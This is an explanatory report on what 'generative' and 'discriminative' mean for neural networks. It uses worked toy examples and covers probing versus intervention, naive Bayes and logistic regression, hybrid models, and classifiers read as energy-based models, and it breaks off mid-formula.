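# Generative and discriminative labels for neural networks: what a model was built to do and what it contains

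## What "generative" and "discriminative" say about a model

A generative model represents the probability of every combination of an input and the facts behind it. A discriminative model represents only the probability of those facts given the input. For example, a program that names the animal in a photograph could be generative and represent how common each animal is and what each tends to look like in a picture, or it could be discriminative and might contain only a rule for getting from picture to name. The terms were developed for small statistical classifiers, whose makers wrote down the probabilities they wanted. Researchers now apply them to large neural networks and to the primate visual system, where nobody wrote the probabilities down. In these cases, the same label can refer to what the makers intended, what the system ended up encoding, or how it computes.

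### One conditional, two joints

*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy world in which a graphics engine draws a bear, either a teddy or a real one, at some distance from the viewer. The viewer gets the image and has to work out the facts that produced it, such as the bear's size and distance. Statisticians call these facts latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities that help produce the input.

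A cut-down version needs only two quantities. Let z be the kind of bear and x the size of its image, small or large. Real bears are bigger, but a distant bear makes a small image and a nearby teddy makes a large one, so the image never quite settles the matter. Suppose there are two such worlds, with these probabilities:

| | Teddy, small image | Real bear, small image | Teddy, large image | Real bear, large image |
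|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| World 2 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Each row is a joint distribution, p(x, z), which gives the probability of every combination of input and hidden variable. The other distributions can be calculated from it by adding and dividing. Adding up the teddies gives the prior, p(z), which is how common each hidden state is before anyone looks. It is 0.5 for teddies in World 1 and 0.74 in World 2. Dividing the small teddies by all the teddies gives a likelihood, p(x|z), the probability of an input given the hidden state. Here p(small|teddy) is 0.8 in World 1 and about 0.97 in World 2. Dividing the small teddies by all the small images gives the conditional distribution, p(z|x), which is what a viewer wants to know. p(teddy|small) is 0.8 in both worlds (0.40/0.50 in World 1 and 0.72/0.90 in World 2), and p(teddy|large) is 0.2 in both.

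Bayes' rule ties these quantities together:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

In World 2 the right-hand side for a small image is roughly 0.97 × 0.74 / 0.90, which is 0.8 again. Anyone who has the joint distribution can therefore recover the conditional, but not the reverse. A viewer who knows only that small images are teddies 80 per cent of the time, and large ones 20 per cent of the time, will name bears equally well in either world and can't tell which world it is. To recover the joint distribution, the viewer also needs p(x), how common each image is. Small and large images are equally common in World 1, but small ones are nine times as common as large ones in World 2. Multiplying the same conditional by a different p(x) gives a different, equally valid joint distribution.

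### The textbook definitions

The usual reference is Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. It defines a generative classifier as one that learns a model of p(x, y) for input x and label y, uses Bayes' rule to get p(y|x), and picks the most probable label. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly or learns a map from inputs to labels without using probabilities. Their standard examples are naive Bayes (generative) and logistic regression (discriminative), and *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) still introduces the distinction with the same two methods.

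Naive Bayes estimates the prior p(y) and the likelihood p(x|y) by counting. For a yes-or-no label and n yes-or-no features, Mitchell (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, calculates that the likelihood alone requires estimating 2(2ⁿ − 1) separate numbers, which is over two billion when n is 30. The "naive" assumption that the features are independent of one another within each class cuts this to 2n. Logistic regression instead assumes that p(y = 1|x) has the form 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), with one weight in w for each feature and a constant b. It adjusts the weights to make the labels in the training data as probable as possible, without estimating p(y), p(x|y) or how often any x occurs.

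A generative model describes the inputs as well as the labels, which is more than classification requires. Ng and Jordan quote Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly and never solve a more general one on the way, but they also found a possible advantage to the generative method. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. Under suitable conditions, however, naive Bayes gets close to its own best performance after a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of input features, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to the number of features. A modeller with few examples may therefore do better with the generative method, even though it describes the inputs crudely.

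There is some disagreement about what exactly the label attaches to. Engineers often speak of "discriminative training" of a generative model, meaning that they take a formula for p(x, y) and tune it only to get p(y|x) right. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, objects that this changes the model and not the training. He rewrites the procedure as a joint distribution with two independent sets of parameters, θ for the conditional and θ′ for the inputs:

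q(x, y) = p(y|x, θ) p(x|θ′)

Since the two sets are independent, whatever the data show about p(x) has no effect on θ. In the bear example, θ would contain the 0.8 and the 0.2, and θ′ would contain whatever distinguishes World 1 from World 2. On Minka's view, "discriminative" refers to a distribution whose parameters are split this way. This view has the merit of making the label a fact about a formula, but it helps less with a trained network for which nobody has such a formula.

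*A Tale of Three Probabilistic Families* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses "generative" more narrowly, for models that transform latent variables into a signal. It places models that assign probabilities to signals by scoring their features, without latent variables, in a separate "descriptive" family. This report follows the broader usage, in which a model is generative if it expresses a joint distribution in any form.

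### Goal, information and algorithm

The paper by Peters and colleagues grew out of an organised dispute between vision scientists who favoured discriminative accounts of the brain and others who favoured generative ones. *Reaching Across the Aisle to Find the Algorithms of Vision* (2021), the Simons Foundation's report on the opening event, describes the usage in neuroscience as a set of loose associations. People think of discriminative models as feedforward, fast, supervised and specialised to a task, and of generative models as slow, flexible, unsupervised and full of feedback connections. Niko Kriegeskorte, a Columbia University neuroscientist who took part, said that these associations break down when examined in more detail.

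Peters and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to researchers looking at models on different levels. Some researchers look at a model's computational goal and the information in it, and ask whether either involves p(x, z) or just p(z|x). This is close to the textbook sense of the terms. Others look at representations and algorithms, meaning the model's parts and how they interact. Researchers working at this level look inside the model for a component that returns the prior, another that returns the likelihood, and a procedure that combines them.

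In the bear example, one program stores two numbers, 0.8 for small images and 0.2 for large ones, and looks up the answer. Another draws a guess at the kind of bear from the prior, checks how probable the observed image would be if the guess were right, keeps the guess if that probability is high enough, and otherwise draws again. Both programs perform inference, which means computing an estimate of z from x, but only the guessing program does so with generative parts. A model can be generative at one level and discriminative at the other, as Peters and colleagues show with four miniature models. They offer the levels to help explain the dispute, not to sort models. Some writers define the labels at the level of the computation. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) bases the label on how a classifier arrives at the conditional, so even naive Bayes can be generative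 or discriminative.

Within the upper level, Peters and colleagues also distinguish a model's computational goal from the information it contains, and this is the important distinction for trained networks. The computational goal is what the modeller meant the model to represent, usually written into the training objective. The contained information is what the finished model encodes. The two can hardly differ in a table that somebody typed in by hand. But a modeller controls what a network encodes only through its architecture, learning rule, training data and objective, so the result can fall short of the goal. Naive Bayes does so in a small way, because its maker wants the joint distribution but the model represents a wrong one whenever features depend on each other within a class. A model can also go beyond its goal, as when one built for p(z|x) comes to encode aspects of p(x, z) too.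 Peters and colleagues call this emergent capture and give a recurrent network for object classification as a hypothetical example.

After drawing this distinction, they largely consider the case in which goal and information coincide. This simplification is fair for a debate about hypotheses of brain function, where the modeller starts from the goal and builds the model from there, but it affects what one can take from the paper. For example, they write that intermediate representations capture the statistical structure of the data under the generative approach but not under the discriminative one. This follows almost from the definitions if goal and information are assumed to coincide, but if they can differ, it is a claim about particular networks that someone has to check by looking inside them.

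### What the labels leave open

A generative model need not have a mechanism for producing anything, although the word "generative" and present-day talk of generative AI suggest that it does. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, derive the name from the possibility of drawing synthetic examples from the joint distribution. A model may return the probability of any image and bear but have no mechanism for drawing new ones. The table above is such a model, and drawing a stream of bears from it requires adding a random number generator and a rule for using it. Peters and colleagues make the same point about reconstruction, noting that a model may contain no step that looks like rebuilding an input even though the information needed to rebuild it is there.

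A discriminative model can do tasks other than classification. If its target is continuous, such as the distance of the bear in metres, the task is regression. The target can also be a long list of quantities, some categories and some measurements. Conversely, many classifiers, including naive Bayes, are generative.

A network's wiring doesn't show which label fits it either. Inverting a generative model, which means getting from p(x|z) and p(z) to p(z|x), often takes many rounds of computation, which suits recurrent networks. But a single feedforward pass can invert a linear generative model exactly, and a feedforward network can approximate the inverse in other cases. Engineers also train recurrent networks as plain classifiers. Sampling, iteration and top-down signals can all occur under either framework, so finding one of them in a system may be no evidence about which label fits.

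Generative and discriminative models differ somewhat in the supervision they need. A generative model can be trained with or without labels, and Bishop and Lasserre show why by writing out what training maximises. Leaving aside any prior on the parameters, the generative objective is a product of p(x, y) over the labelled examples and p(x) over the unlabelled ones, where p(x) is the sum of p(x, y) over all labels. The discriminative objective includes only p(y|x) over the labelled examples, so unlabelled data do not affect it. A thousand unlabelled bear pictures, nine hundred of them small, would be strong evidence for World 2 over World 1 but would not change p(teddy|small). Peters and colleagues conclude that discriminative models need pairs of x and z to learn from, but a human annotator need not supply them. In contrastive learning, which the Simons Foundation report treats as a hybrid,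 a network learns to discriminate without human labels by grouping different crops of one image and separating crops of different images.

### Three senses of "contains"

If the information a model contains can differ from what the model was built to do, we have to find out what it contains. Saying that a model "contains" information can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own test.

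Information may be computable from the model's outputs. To test this, one computes the quantity of interest from the outputs alone and compares the result with the true distribution or with data the model has not seen. The look-up program for bears fails this test for the joint distribution, since its outputs, 0.8 and 0.2, are not enough to determine the joint probability of 0.72. The test must not credit the model with information that comes from its inputs. Averaging the program's outputs over a thousand pictures from World 2 gives the correct share of teddies, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, but the program supplied only the conditional probabilities, and the 0.9 came from the pictures.

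Passing the test doesn't show how the model is organised. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Someone could reconstruct the rules of the game from the program's outputs. Li and colleagues still think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game, because they are interested in what happens inside it and whether good performance would carry over to new cases.

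Information may instead be readable from the activations, the numbers that a network's units compute as it processes an input. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple and often linear model trained to predict some quantity from the activations and then evaluated on new examples. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations in one layer and W and b are fitted to known values of the quantity.

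Researchers disagree about how simple the probe must be. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing an input cannot add to the information it carries about anything else. The paper shows that, under a mild assumption, a language network's activations hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. It recommends using the best probe available, without artificial limits. Li and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. If the probe can be arbitrarily complex, its success mainly shows that the data held the information and that the network did not destroy it. So they fix a class of simple functions in advance and add a control, which requires that the same kind of simple function not already work on the raw input. The control matters because tables of which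 words occur near which others, built without a neural network, already hold a rough linear picture of relations such as that between a country and its capital. The restricted probe with the control is the more useful test of what training put into a network, because an unrestricted probe would succeed on almost any network that keeps its input intact.

Probing provides limited evidence that a network is generative, because a probe typically reads out a value, such as the distance to a particular bear, rather than a distribution. If a network is trained to output z, finding z in its activations is expected and doesn't support the idea that the network has captured the joint distribution. Finding a quantity that the conditional distribution doesn't require would be stronger evidence. Examples include how unusual the image is, or a property of the scene that doesn't affect the answer.

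The model may also use the information to reach its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, and a probe will still read them. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations that carry it and checking whether the output changes as it should. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats probes as a source of hypotheses that interventions then have to confirm.

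*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows how far the information a probe can read from a network can differ from the information the network uses. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and carries a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch, plus a summary token that feeds the final answer. They applied both tests at each of the network's twelve layers. They used probes to try to read the count from single tokens. For the intervention, they used activation patching. They ran the network on an image with two objects and on a copy with one object removed, transplanted a token from one run into the same place in the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

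In the final layers, a probe could read the count from an object's token with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting that token had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet transplanting the token of an object present in both images flipped the answer from one to two, or from two to one. The count could be read from the summary token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but transplanting that token flipped the answer only near the end. These results come from one small network on an artificial task, and the transplants covered 20 pairs of images. Transplanting a single token might also have no effect because several tokens carry the count redundantly and later layers draw on them together. Even so, the results show that the information a probe reads best is not always what the network relies on most.

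*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar split with another method. It breaks a model's activations into features and ranks each one twice, by how heavily a probe weights it and by how much disturbing it shifts the model's preference between True and False. Many features affected the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. Others affected both, so a probe can pick up features the model uses, but its weights alone do not show which features those are.

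Whether a network uses information also depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform a specified task. The paper objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation less general and therefore less explanatory. But a claim about use still has to refer to a task. A network might use information about how common an image is when its task is to flag unusual pictures, but not when its task is to name the bear.

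## Small models that give the same answer under different labels

A model's goal and its contents are easiest to tell apart in models small enough to write out in full. Peters and colleagues describe four such models, A to D, and an example shows how they differ. The task is to estimate a hidden quantity z, such as an object's size compared with the average, from an input x. Suppose that z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that x is z plus independent noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1.

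Part of the variation in x comes from z and the rest from noise. The best estimate, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, scales x down to the share that comes from z:

estimate of z = x × var(z) / (var(z) + var(noise)) = x × 1 / (1 + 1) = x/2

An input of 2 gives an estimate of 1. The full conditional distribution p(z|x) is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2.

### Four models that halve the input

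Model A is a single number, 0.5. Its maker collected pairs of x and z, ran a linear regression and kept the weight.

Model B has one component that returns the prior density of any z, another that returns the likelihood of x given z, and a procedure that searches for a good z. For an input of 2, the search might try these candidates:

| Candidate z | Prior density | Likelihood of x = 2 | Product |
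|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.130 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.059 |
| 1.5 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.022 |

The product peaks at z = 1, which is x/2 again. The search has to maximize the product to find this value. Peters and colleagues suggest, as an example, drawing several candidates from the prior and returning the one with the highest likelihood. With enough draws, that procedure would settle near z = 2, where the likelihood peaks.

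Model C has the same weight as A, but its maker calculated 0.5 from the two known variances, using the formula above, instead of running a regression. Model D is C plus a component that returns p(x), the density of each input. This component isn't used to estimate z. Here x has variance 2, so the density at x = 2 is about 0.104.

Peters and colleagues consider B and D clearly generative in their goal. Only B is also clearly generative in its parts, since it alone has a separate prior and likelihood. D instead represents the joint distribution as p(x) times p(z|x). For x = 2 and z = 1, this is 0.104 times the conditional density of 0.564, or 0.059, the same as the product in the table. Calculating that density requires the variance of 1/2 around the estimate, which a weight alone doesn't include. Strictly, A and C contain only the mean of p(z|x), and D also needs to store the spread or a rule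 for working it out.

Now let both variances be 4. The weight is 4/(4 + 4), which is still 0.5, so A and C don't change. But the variance of x rises from 2 to 8, and the variance of z around its estimate rises from 1/2 to 2. An input of 4, which was nearly three standard deviations from the mean, is now only 1.4 standard deviations away. B and D would need new numbers to describe the new distributions.

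The weight is 0.5 whenever z and the noise have equal variances. It is also 0.5 if there is no noise and x is always exactly twice z. So no one could recover the joint distribution from the weight alone. Someone who already knew that x was z plus independent noise could recover the ratio of the two variances, but not their size.

Peters and colleagues mention the encoder of a variational autoencoder as a neural counterpart of model C. The autoencoder's other network, the decoder, turns a hidden z into a distribution over inputs. For example, it may output the mean and variance of a normal distribution (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025, *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information*). The decoder and a simple prior over z make up a generative model. Inverting the decoder exactly is usually too hard, so engineers train the encoder alongside it to approximate p(z|x) in one pass.

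If an engineer keeps the encoder and deletes the decoder, the remaining network maps inputs to estimates of z, as an ordinary regression network does. The engineer could also have made a counterpart of model A by sampling z from the prior, using the decoder to generate inputs, and training a new network to predict z from them. The two networks could compute nearly the same function, although the first was built as part of a model of the joint distribution and the second to give only the conditional. An encoder usually outputs a spread as well as a mean, so it holds more of p(z|x) than a bare weight does, but it still doesn't output p(x).

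### Should the maker's intention count?

A and C have the same weight and parts, and they give the same output for every input. Peters and colleagues ask whether the difference in intention should still affect their labels, but do not answer the question.

The argument against basing the label on intention is that no test on the two models could reveal what each was built to do. Such a label describes a model's history, so it can't be assigned to a model that arrives without documentation or to a system that had no maker. It can also mislead, because a reader told that C is generative may expect it to contain a prior that it doesn't have.

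One argument for counting the maker's intention is that it explains what the weight is for and how to correct it. Suppose the variance of z rises to 4 while the noise variance stays at 1, so that the right weight becomes 0.8. The maker of C can calculate this from the new variances, but the maker of A has to collect new pairs of x and z. Intention also sets the standard for what counts as a mistake, since a weight of 0.45 is right for some pairs of variances and wrong for others. A search for the cause of a mistake would start with the sample for A and with the assumed variances for C.

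These arguments support using the label for two purposes. When someone is building, repairing or updating a system, the maker's goal is useful information, and it makes sense to say that C came from a generative model. When someone is interpreting a finished system, the objection seems decisive. C's maker calculates 0.8 using knowledge in the maker's notes, whereas B contains that knowledge and can be updated by changing one number in its prior. A and C are both discriminative if judged by what they contain, and the intention behind C is at most a hint about what to look for.

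### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

With A and C, the two goals led to the same weight. Naive Bayes and logistic regression show what happens when the goals share a formula but can lead to different weights. Take yes-or-no features, and let aᵢ be the probability that feature i is present in one class and bᵢ the probability that it is present in the other. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the features, so the logarithm of the odds between the classes is a sum with one term per feature. Each term can take only two values, so it is a constant plus a weight times xᵢ. The weight is

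wᵢ = log [aᵢ(1 − bᵢ) / (bᵢ(1 − aᵢ))]

The remaining constants and the log odds of the classes add up to the constant b, and the result is the logistic regression formula.

In World 1 of the previous section, 80 per cent of teddies and 20 per cent of real bears produce a small image. In World 2 the figures are about 97 and 69 per cent, and teddies are more common. The naive Bayes tables for the two worlds describe different joint distributions, but they convert to the same weights. If x is 1 for a small image and 0 for a large one, both sets of tables give w = log 16 and b = −log 4.

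The same happens with continuous features. Ohl and colleagues give the formula for two normally distributed classes with equal variances, where the weight is the distance between the class means divided by the variance. Classes centred at −1 and 2 with variance 1 give a weight of 3. So do classes centred at −2.5 and 3.5 with variance 2, and the constant b is also the same if the classes are equally common.

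The conversion also works in the other direction. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) notes that, for discrete inputs, any logistic regression classifier has a naive Bayes counterpart with the same decision boundary. Training naive Bayes to maximise the conditional probability of the labels gives logistic regression, while treating the logistic formula as a joint distribution and maximising the joint probability gives naive Bayes. Ng and Jordan call two such methods a generative-discriminative pair, and they compare pairs because the two methods differ only in what they are trained to maximise.

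Their proof shows why naive Bayes can get close to its own best performance after fewer examples than logistic regression needs. With n features, naive Bayes estimates about 2n probabilities by counting, and the chance that any given estimate is far off falls exponentially with the number of examples. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of estimates that could go wrong, but a fixed number of extra examples offsets this.

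Accurate estimates don't guarantee accurate decisions, however, because n small errors can add up. The result therefore also requires that few inputs lie near the boundary between the classes. Ng and Jordan show that this holds if, for instance, the features are independent within each class and a fixed share of them carry information about the label.

They tested the prediction on 15 datasets from a public repository, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. For each training-set size, they averaged the error on unseen examples over 1,000 random splits of the data. Naive Bayes typically did better with small training sets, and logistic regression caught up and often overtook it as the sets grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to supply enough training examples.

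This pattern may not hold for every pair. In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with a different generative method and found a much smaller difference in efficiency. Ng and Jordan point out that Efron's method estimates all the correlations between features, so it needs at least on the order of n examples anyway. Naive Bayes thus learns quickly because of its crude assumption about the inputs as well as its generative goal.

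Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They note that Xue and Titterington had challenged Ng and Jordan's findings in 2008, and that nobody had systematically compared the approaches with transformers of different sizes. They trained networks with 1, 6 or 12 layers from scratch on nine text classification datasets, with training sets ranging from 128 labelled examples to the full dataset. With five methods and three random seeds, this came to 2,835 runs.

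The discriminative method used an encoder that read the text and output p(y|x), the probability of each label given the text. One generative method put the label before the text and trained a network to predict each successive word. To classify a new text, it computed the text's probability after each possible label and picked the label that gave the highest probability. Another generative method, text diffusion, trained a network to restore texts that had words masked out.

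The results depended on model size. With one layer, every method was close to chance on small training sets, and only the encoder improved as the data grew. With six layers, diffusion led on small training sets and the encoder overtook it as the data grew. With 12 layers, both generative methods beat the encoder on small training sets and their lead shrank with more data, much as Ng and Jordan would have predicted. But on the full datasets, the best 12-layer method was a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words around them. Kasa and colleagues call it pseudo-generative because it only approximates a joint distribution. Ng and Jordan's rule therefore held only for some model sizes and some pairs of methods. The comparison is also less controlled than the one between naive Bayes and logistic regression, because the networks differ in more than their goals: the encoder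 reads in both directions, while the next-word predictor reads only from left to right.

Kasa and colleagues tested one variant that resembles model D but is larger. They moved the label from the front of the text to the end, without changing the network or the word-by-word training. The network then represents p(x) followed by p(y|x), instead of p(y) followed by p(x|y). They call this version pseudo-generative too, but the product of its predictions is still a joint distribution. When data were scarce, it generally did worse than the label-first version and varied more between runs, but it did better when data were plentiful. So the order in which a network represents a joint distribution can affect how well it classifies, even though both orders would give the same answers if the network learned the distribution perfectly.

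### A wrong joint distribution and a right decision

Naive Bayes gets the joint distribution wrong when features depend on each other within a class. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* gives an extreme case, a dataset in which every feature appears twice. In World 1, teddies and real bears are equally common and a small image favours a teddy by odds of 4 to 1, so the right probability that a small image shows a teddy is 0.8. If the dataset has two identical columns that record whether the image is small, naive Bayes treats them as independent evidence and multiplies the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, which gives a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. The model still chooses "teddy", which is the best available decision, but it is overconfident.

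The error in the joint distribution is larger than the change from 0.8 to 0.94 suggests. The two columns always agree, but naive Bayes assigns a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to a teddy's image being small in the first column and large in the second, and the same to the reverse. The figures are the same for real bears, so the model puts 32 per cent of its probability on inputs that can't occur. Counting correct answers would not reveal this error.

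The decision may change when there is other evidence. Suppose the picture also has a feature that favours a real bear by 6 to 1, independently of the size of the image. The correct odds of a teddy are then 4 to 6, so the best answer is "real bear". With the doubled column the odds become 16 to 6, and naive Bayes answers "teddy" with a probability of 0.73. Overconfidence also causes problems in systems that pass probabilities on to a later stage, such as the ranking systems that Kasa and colleagues have in mind. Doubling the column doesn't change logistic regression's answer, because the weights on the two copies only have to add up to log 16. The data don't determine how that total is split, but every split gives a probability of 0.8 when image size is the only evidence.

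The 0.94 doesn't even require a likelihood. Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2022), in *Deriving discriminative classifiers from generative models*, rewrite naive Bayes with n features so that it scores each label by

p(y)¹⁻ⁿ × p(y|x₁) × … × p(y|xₙ)

In the example, the teddy scores 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 and the real bear 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5, which is 16 to 1 again. Azeraf and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of models, including hidden Markov chains, which label each item in a sequence, such as each word in a sentence. As in the 2020 paper on naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier, they use "generative" and "discriminative" to describe how someone constructs a classifier. *Linear chain conditional random fields, hidden Markov models, and related classifiers* (2023) goes further and describes all such classifiers as discriminative, because their decisions depend only on the conditional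 distribution.

Azeraf and colleagues argue that language researchers neglected hidden Markov chains for twenty years because the usual way of computing with them can't take in arbitrary features of a word, such as its suffix, and that the rewritten version can. Their argument about the generative and discriminative labels works for a classifier in the narrow sense of a rule that turns inputs into answers, but not for everything a model may contain. A naive Bayes program that stores how often each feature occurs in each class still holds a joint distribution, accurate or not, whichever formula it uses to pick a class.

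### Minka's two sets of parameters

Writing out the likelihood shows why Minka regards "discriminative training" as a change of model. For a model p(x, y|θ) and a set of labelled examples, the likelihood is the product of p(xᵢ, yᵢ|θ) over the examples, and each factor equals p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) times p(xᵢ|θ). "Discriminative training" drops p(xᵢ|θ), which also depends on θ, so it doesn't maximise the likelihood of the original model. It does find the θ that maximises the likelihood of Minka's model, in which the inputs have their own parameters, θ′, because the dropped part then depends only on θ′.

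Both sets contain the same kinds of parameters. In naive Bayes, each set would contain the class proportions and the probability of each feature in each class. The original generative model is the special case in which the two sets must be equal.

With the doubled column, the extra freedom allows two sets of values that together reproduce World 1 exactly, which no single set could do. In one good choice of θ, two thirds of teddies and one third of real bears produce a small image. Two small readings then give the correct odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. In the best choice of θ′, teddies always produce small images and real bears always produce large ones. With equal numbers of each, half the inputs are then small in both columns and half are large in both, which is also correct. Combined, the two sets give the correct 0.40 for a teddy with a small image. The true figure of 80 per cent makes naive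 Bayes overconfident, and the values in θ′ would make it completely certain.

The model stores the "two thirds" where naive Bayes keeps p(x|y), but it is whatever value makes the model's answers right. The actual share of teddies that produce small images is 80 per cent. So someone inspecting such a model can't assume that a component used as a likelihood in its formula describes how inputs arise.

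Model D has one part for p(x) and another for p(z|x). Minka calls this form discriminative, while Peters and colleagues call D generative. Minka's label depends on whether the two parts share parameters. If both are computed from the same two variances, then changing the variance of x from 2 to 8, with the weight still at 0.5, must also change the uncertainty about z from 1/2 to 2. If the two parts were fitted separately, evidence about the inputs would not affect the estimate or its uncertainty. Two versions of D with identical numbers could therefore get different labels under Minka's definition, depending on how they would respond to new data.

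Other researchers describe the same procedure differently. In *On Discriminative Joint Density Modeling*, Salojärvi, Puolamäki and Kaski study models trained only on the conditional likelihood and still call them generative models of the joint density. In *Inference with Discriminative Posterior*, Salojärvi, Puolamäki and colleagues (2008) consider a modeller who has put all available prior knowledge into a joint model but knows the model is wrong. They place their method between ordinary generative modelling and regression. Calling such a model generative shows where its formula came from, and the formula can contain real knowledge about the problem. But in the bear example, calling the trained θ a model of the joint density would suggest that two thirds of teddies produce small images. Ohl and colleagues go further than Minka by leaving out θ′. They assume only that they can draw examples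 from the data, and they don't model where the inputs come from.

### Coupling the two sets

If equal parameter sets give a generative model and independent sets give a discriminative one, there should be something in between. Minka suggested a prior distribution that makes θ and θ′ likely to be similar without forcing them to be the same. In 2006, Lasserre, Bishop and Minka, in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, developed the idea and tested it on images, and Bishop and Lasserre set it out in more detail a year later. The prior includes the factor

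exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2σ²)

which penalises the squared distance between the two sets. When σ is close to zero, they have to match and the model is generative. When σ is very large, they are free of each other and the model is discriminative. A setting α, which runs from 0 to 1, controls σ.

The main attraction is that unlabelled data become useful, because inputs without labels affect θ′, which then pulls θ towards it. Some researchers had earlier trained hybrids by maximising a weighted average of the generative and discriminative objectives, which doesn't correspond to training any well-defined model. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, instead divided the parameters, fitting most of them generatively and a small number discriminatively.

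Bishop and Lasserre first tried the coupled model on artificial data. Each of the two classes was a horizontally stretched cloud of 200 points, only two of which had labels. They deliberately gave the model the wrong assumption that the clouds were round. At the generative extreme, the model fitted its round clouds to the overall spread of the points and drew a boundary at right angles to the correct one. At the discriminative extreme, it used only the four labelled points and missed the shape of the clouds. Accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was highest at settings between the two extremes.

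The image test used eight classes, including aeroplanes, cows and faces, with 50 training images per class, only five of them labelled. The test set had 800 images. Intermediate settings again did best. The experiment was small, with five runs, and both tests used few labels, which is when unlabelled data should help most. Later researchers have also mixed generative and discriminative goals in deep networks.

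Loosening the coupling helps only if the model is wrong. If the generative model described the data correctly, one set of parameters could serve both purposes and the extra freedom would only add error. The method also doubles the number of parameters, so it takes more computation. In a published discussion of the paper, the statistician Herbert Lee pointed out that a modeller could instead choose a larger family of models that comes closer to reality, which would make the benefit of blending less clear. Another statistician, Stephen Fienberg, thought it might be better to put the modeller's real beliefs into the prior and keep a likelihood that tries to describe the phenomenon. In the coupled model, θ and θ′ each describe how the same inputs arise, and they can differ at every setting except the generative extreme.

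## An image classifier read as a model of its images

The hybrids of Bishop and Lasserre contain a description of the inputs because their designers built one in. An ordinary image classifier has no such part. It takes the pixels of a photograph, x, computes one raw score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities, p(y|x), which are all it was built to produce. Yet Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the same scores can be read as a joint distribution over images and labels. They concluded that there is "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". This is correct as a statement about formulas, but it needs a good deal of qualification as a statement about what a trained classifier contains.

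### From logits to a density

Researchers call the raw scores logits and write f(x)[y] for the logit of class y. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′])

The sum runs over all classes y′. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the first class has probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88.

Grathwohl and colleagues treat each exponential as a joint probability that still lacks its normalising constant:

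p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Z is the partition function, the constant that makes the total over all images and labels equal to 1. Adding up the classes removes the label:

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

The logarithm of that sum, the log-sum-exp of the logits, is therefore an unnormalised log p(x), which defines the classifier's implicit density. For logits of 2 and 0, the log-sum-exp is about 2.13. Its negative is called the energy of the image, E(x), a term from physics, where states with low energy are more probable. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula, so the new reading doesn't change the classifier's answers.

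Z cannot be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That allows 256³⁰⁷² different images, a number with about 7,400 digits. But Z is the same for every image under a given network, so it cancels in the ratio of two images' densities. If the log-sum-exp is 5 for one image and 3 for another, the density of the first is e², or about 7.4, times that of the second.

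### Training the density

Grathwohl and colleagues then trained a network to get both distributions right, and called it a joint energy-based model. It maximises

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, with the sign reversed. The second term involves Z, but estimating its gradient doesn't require knowing Z. Each training step lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of images drawn from the model itself. If the model's images had the same distribution as the photographs, the two effects would cancel and the density would stop changing.

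Drawing images from the model requires a sampling method, and they used Langevin dynamics. It starts from random pixels and repeats one step many times:

new x = x + (α/2) × ∇ log p(x) + ε

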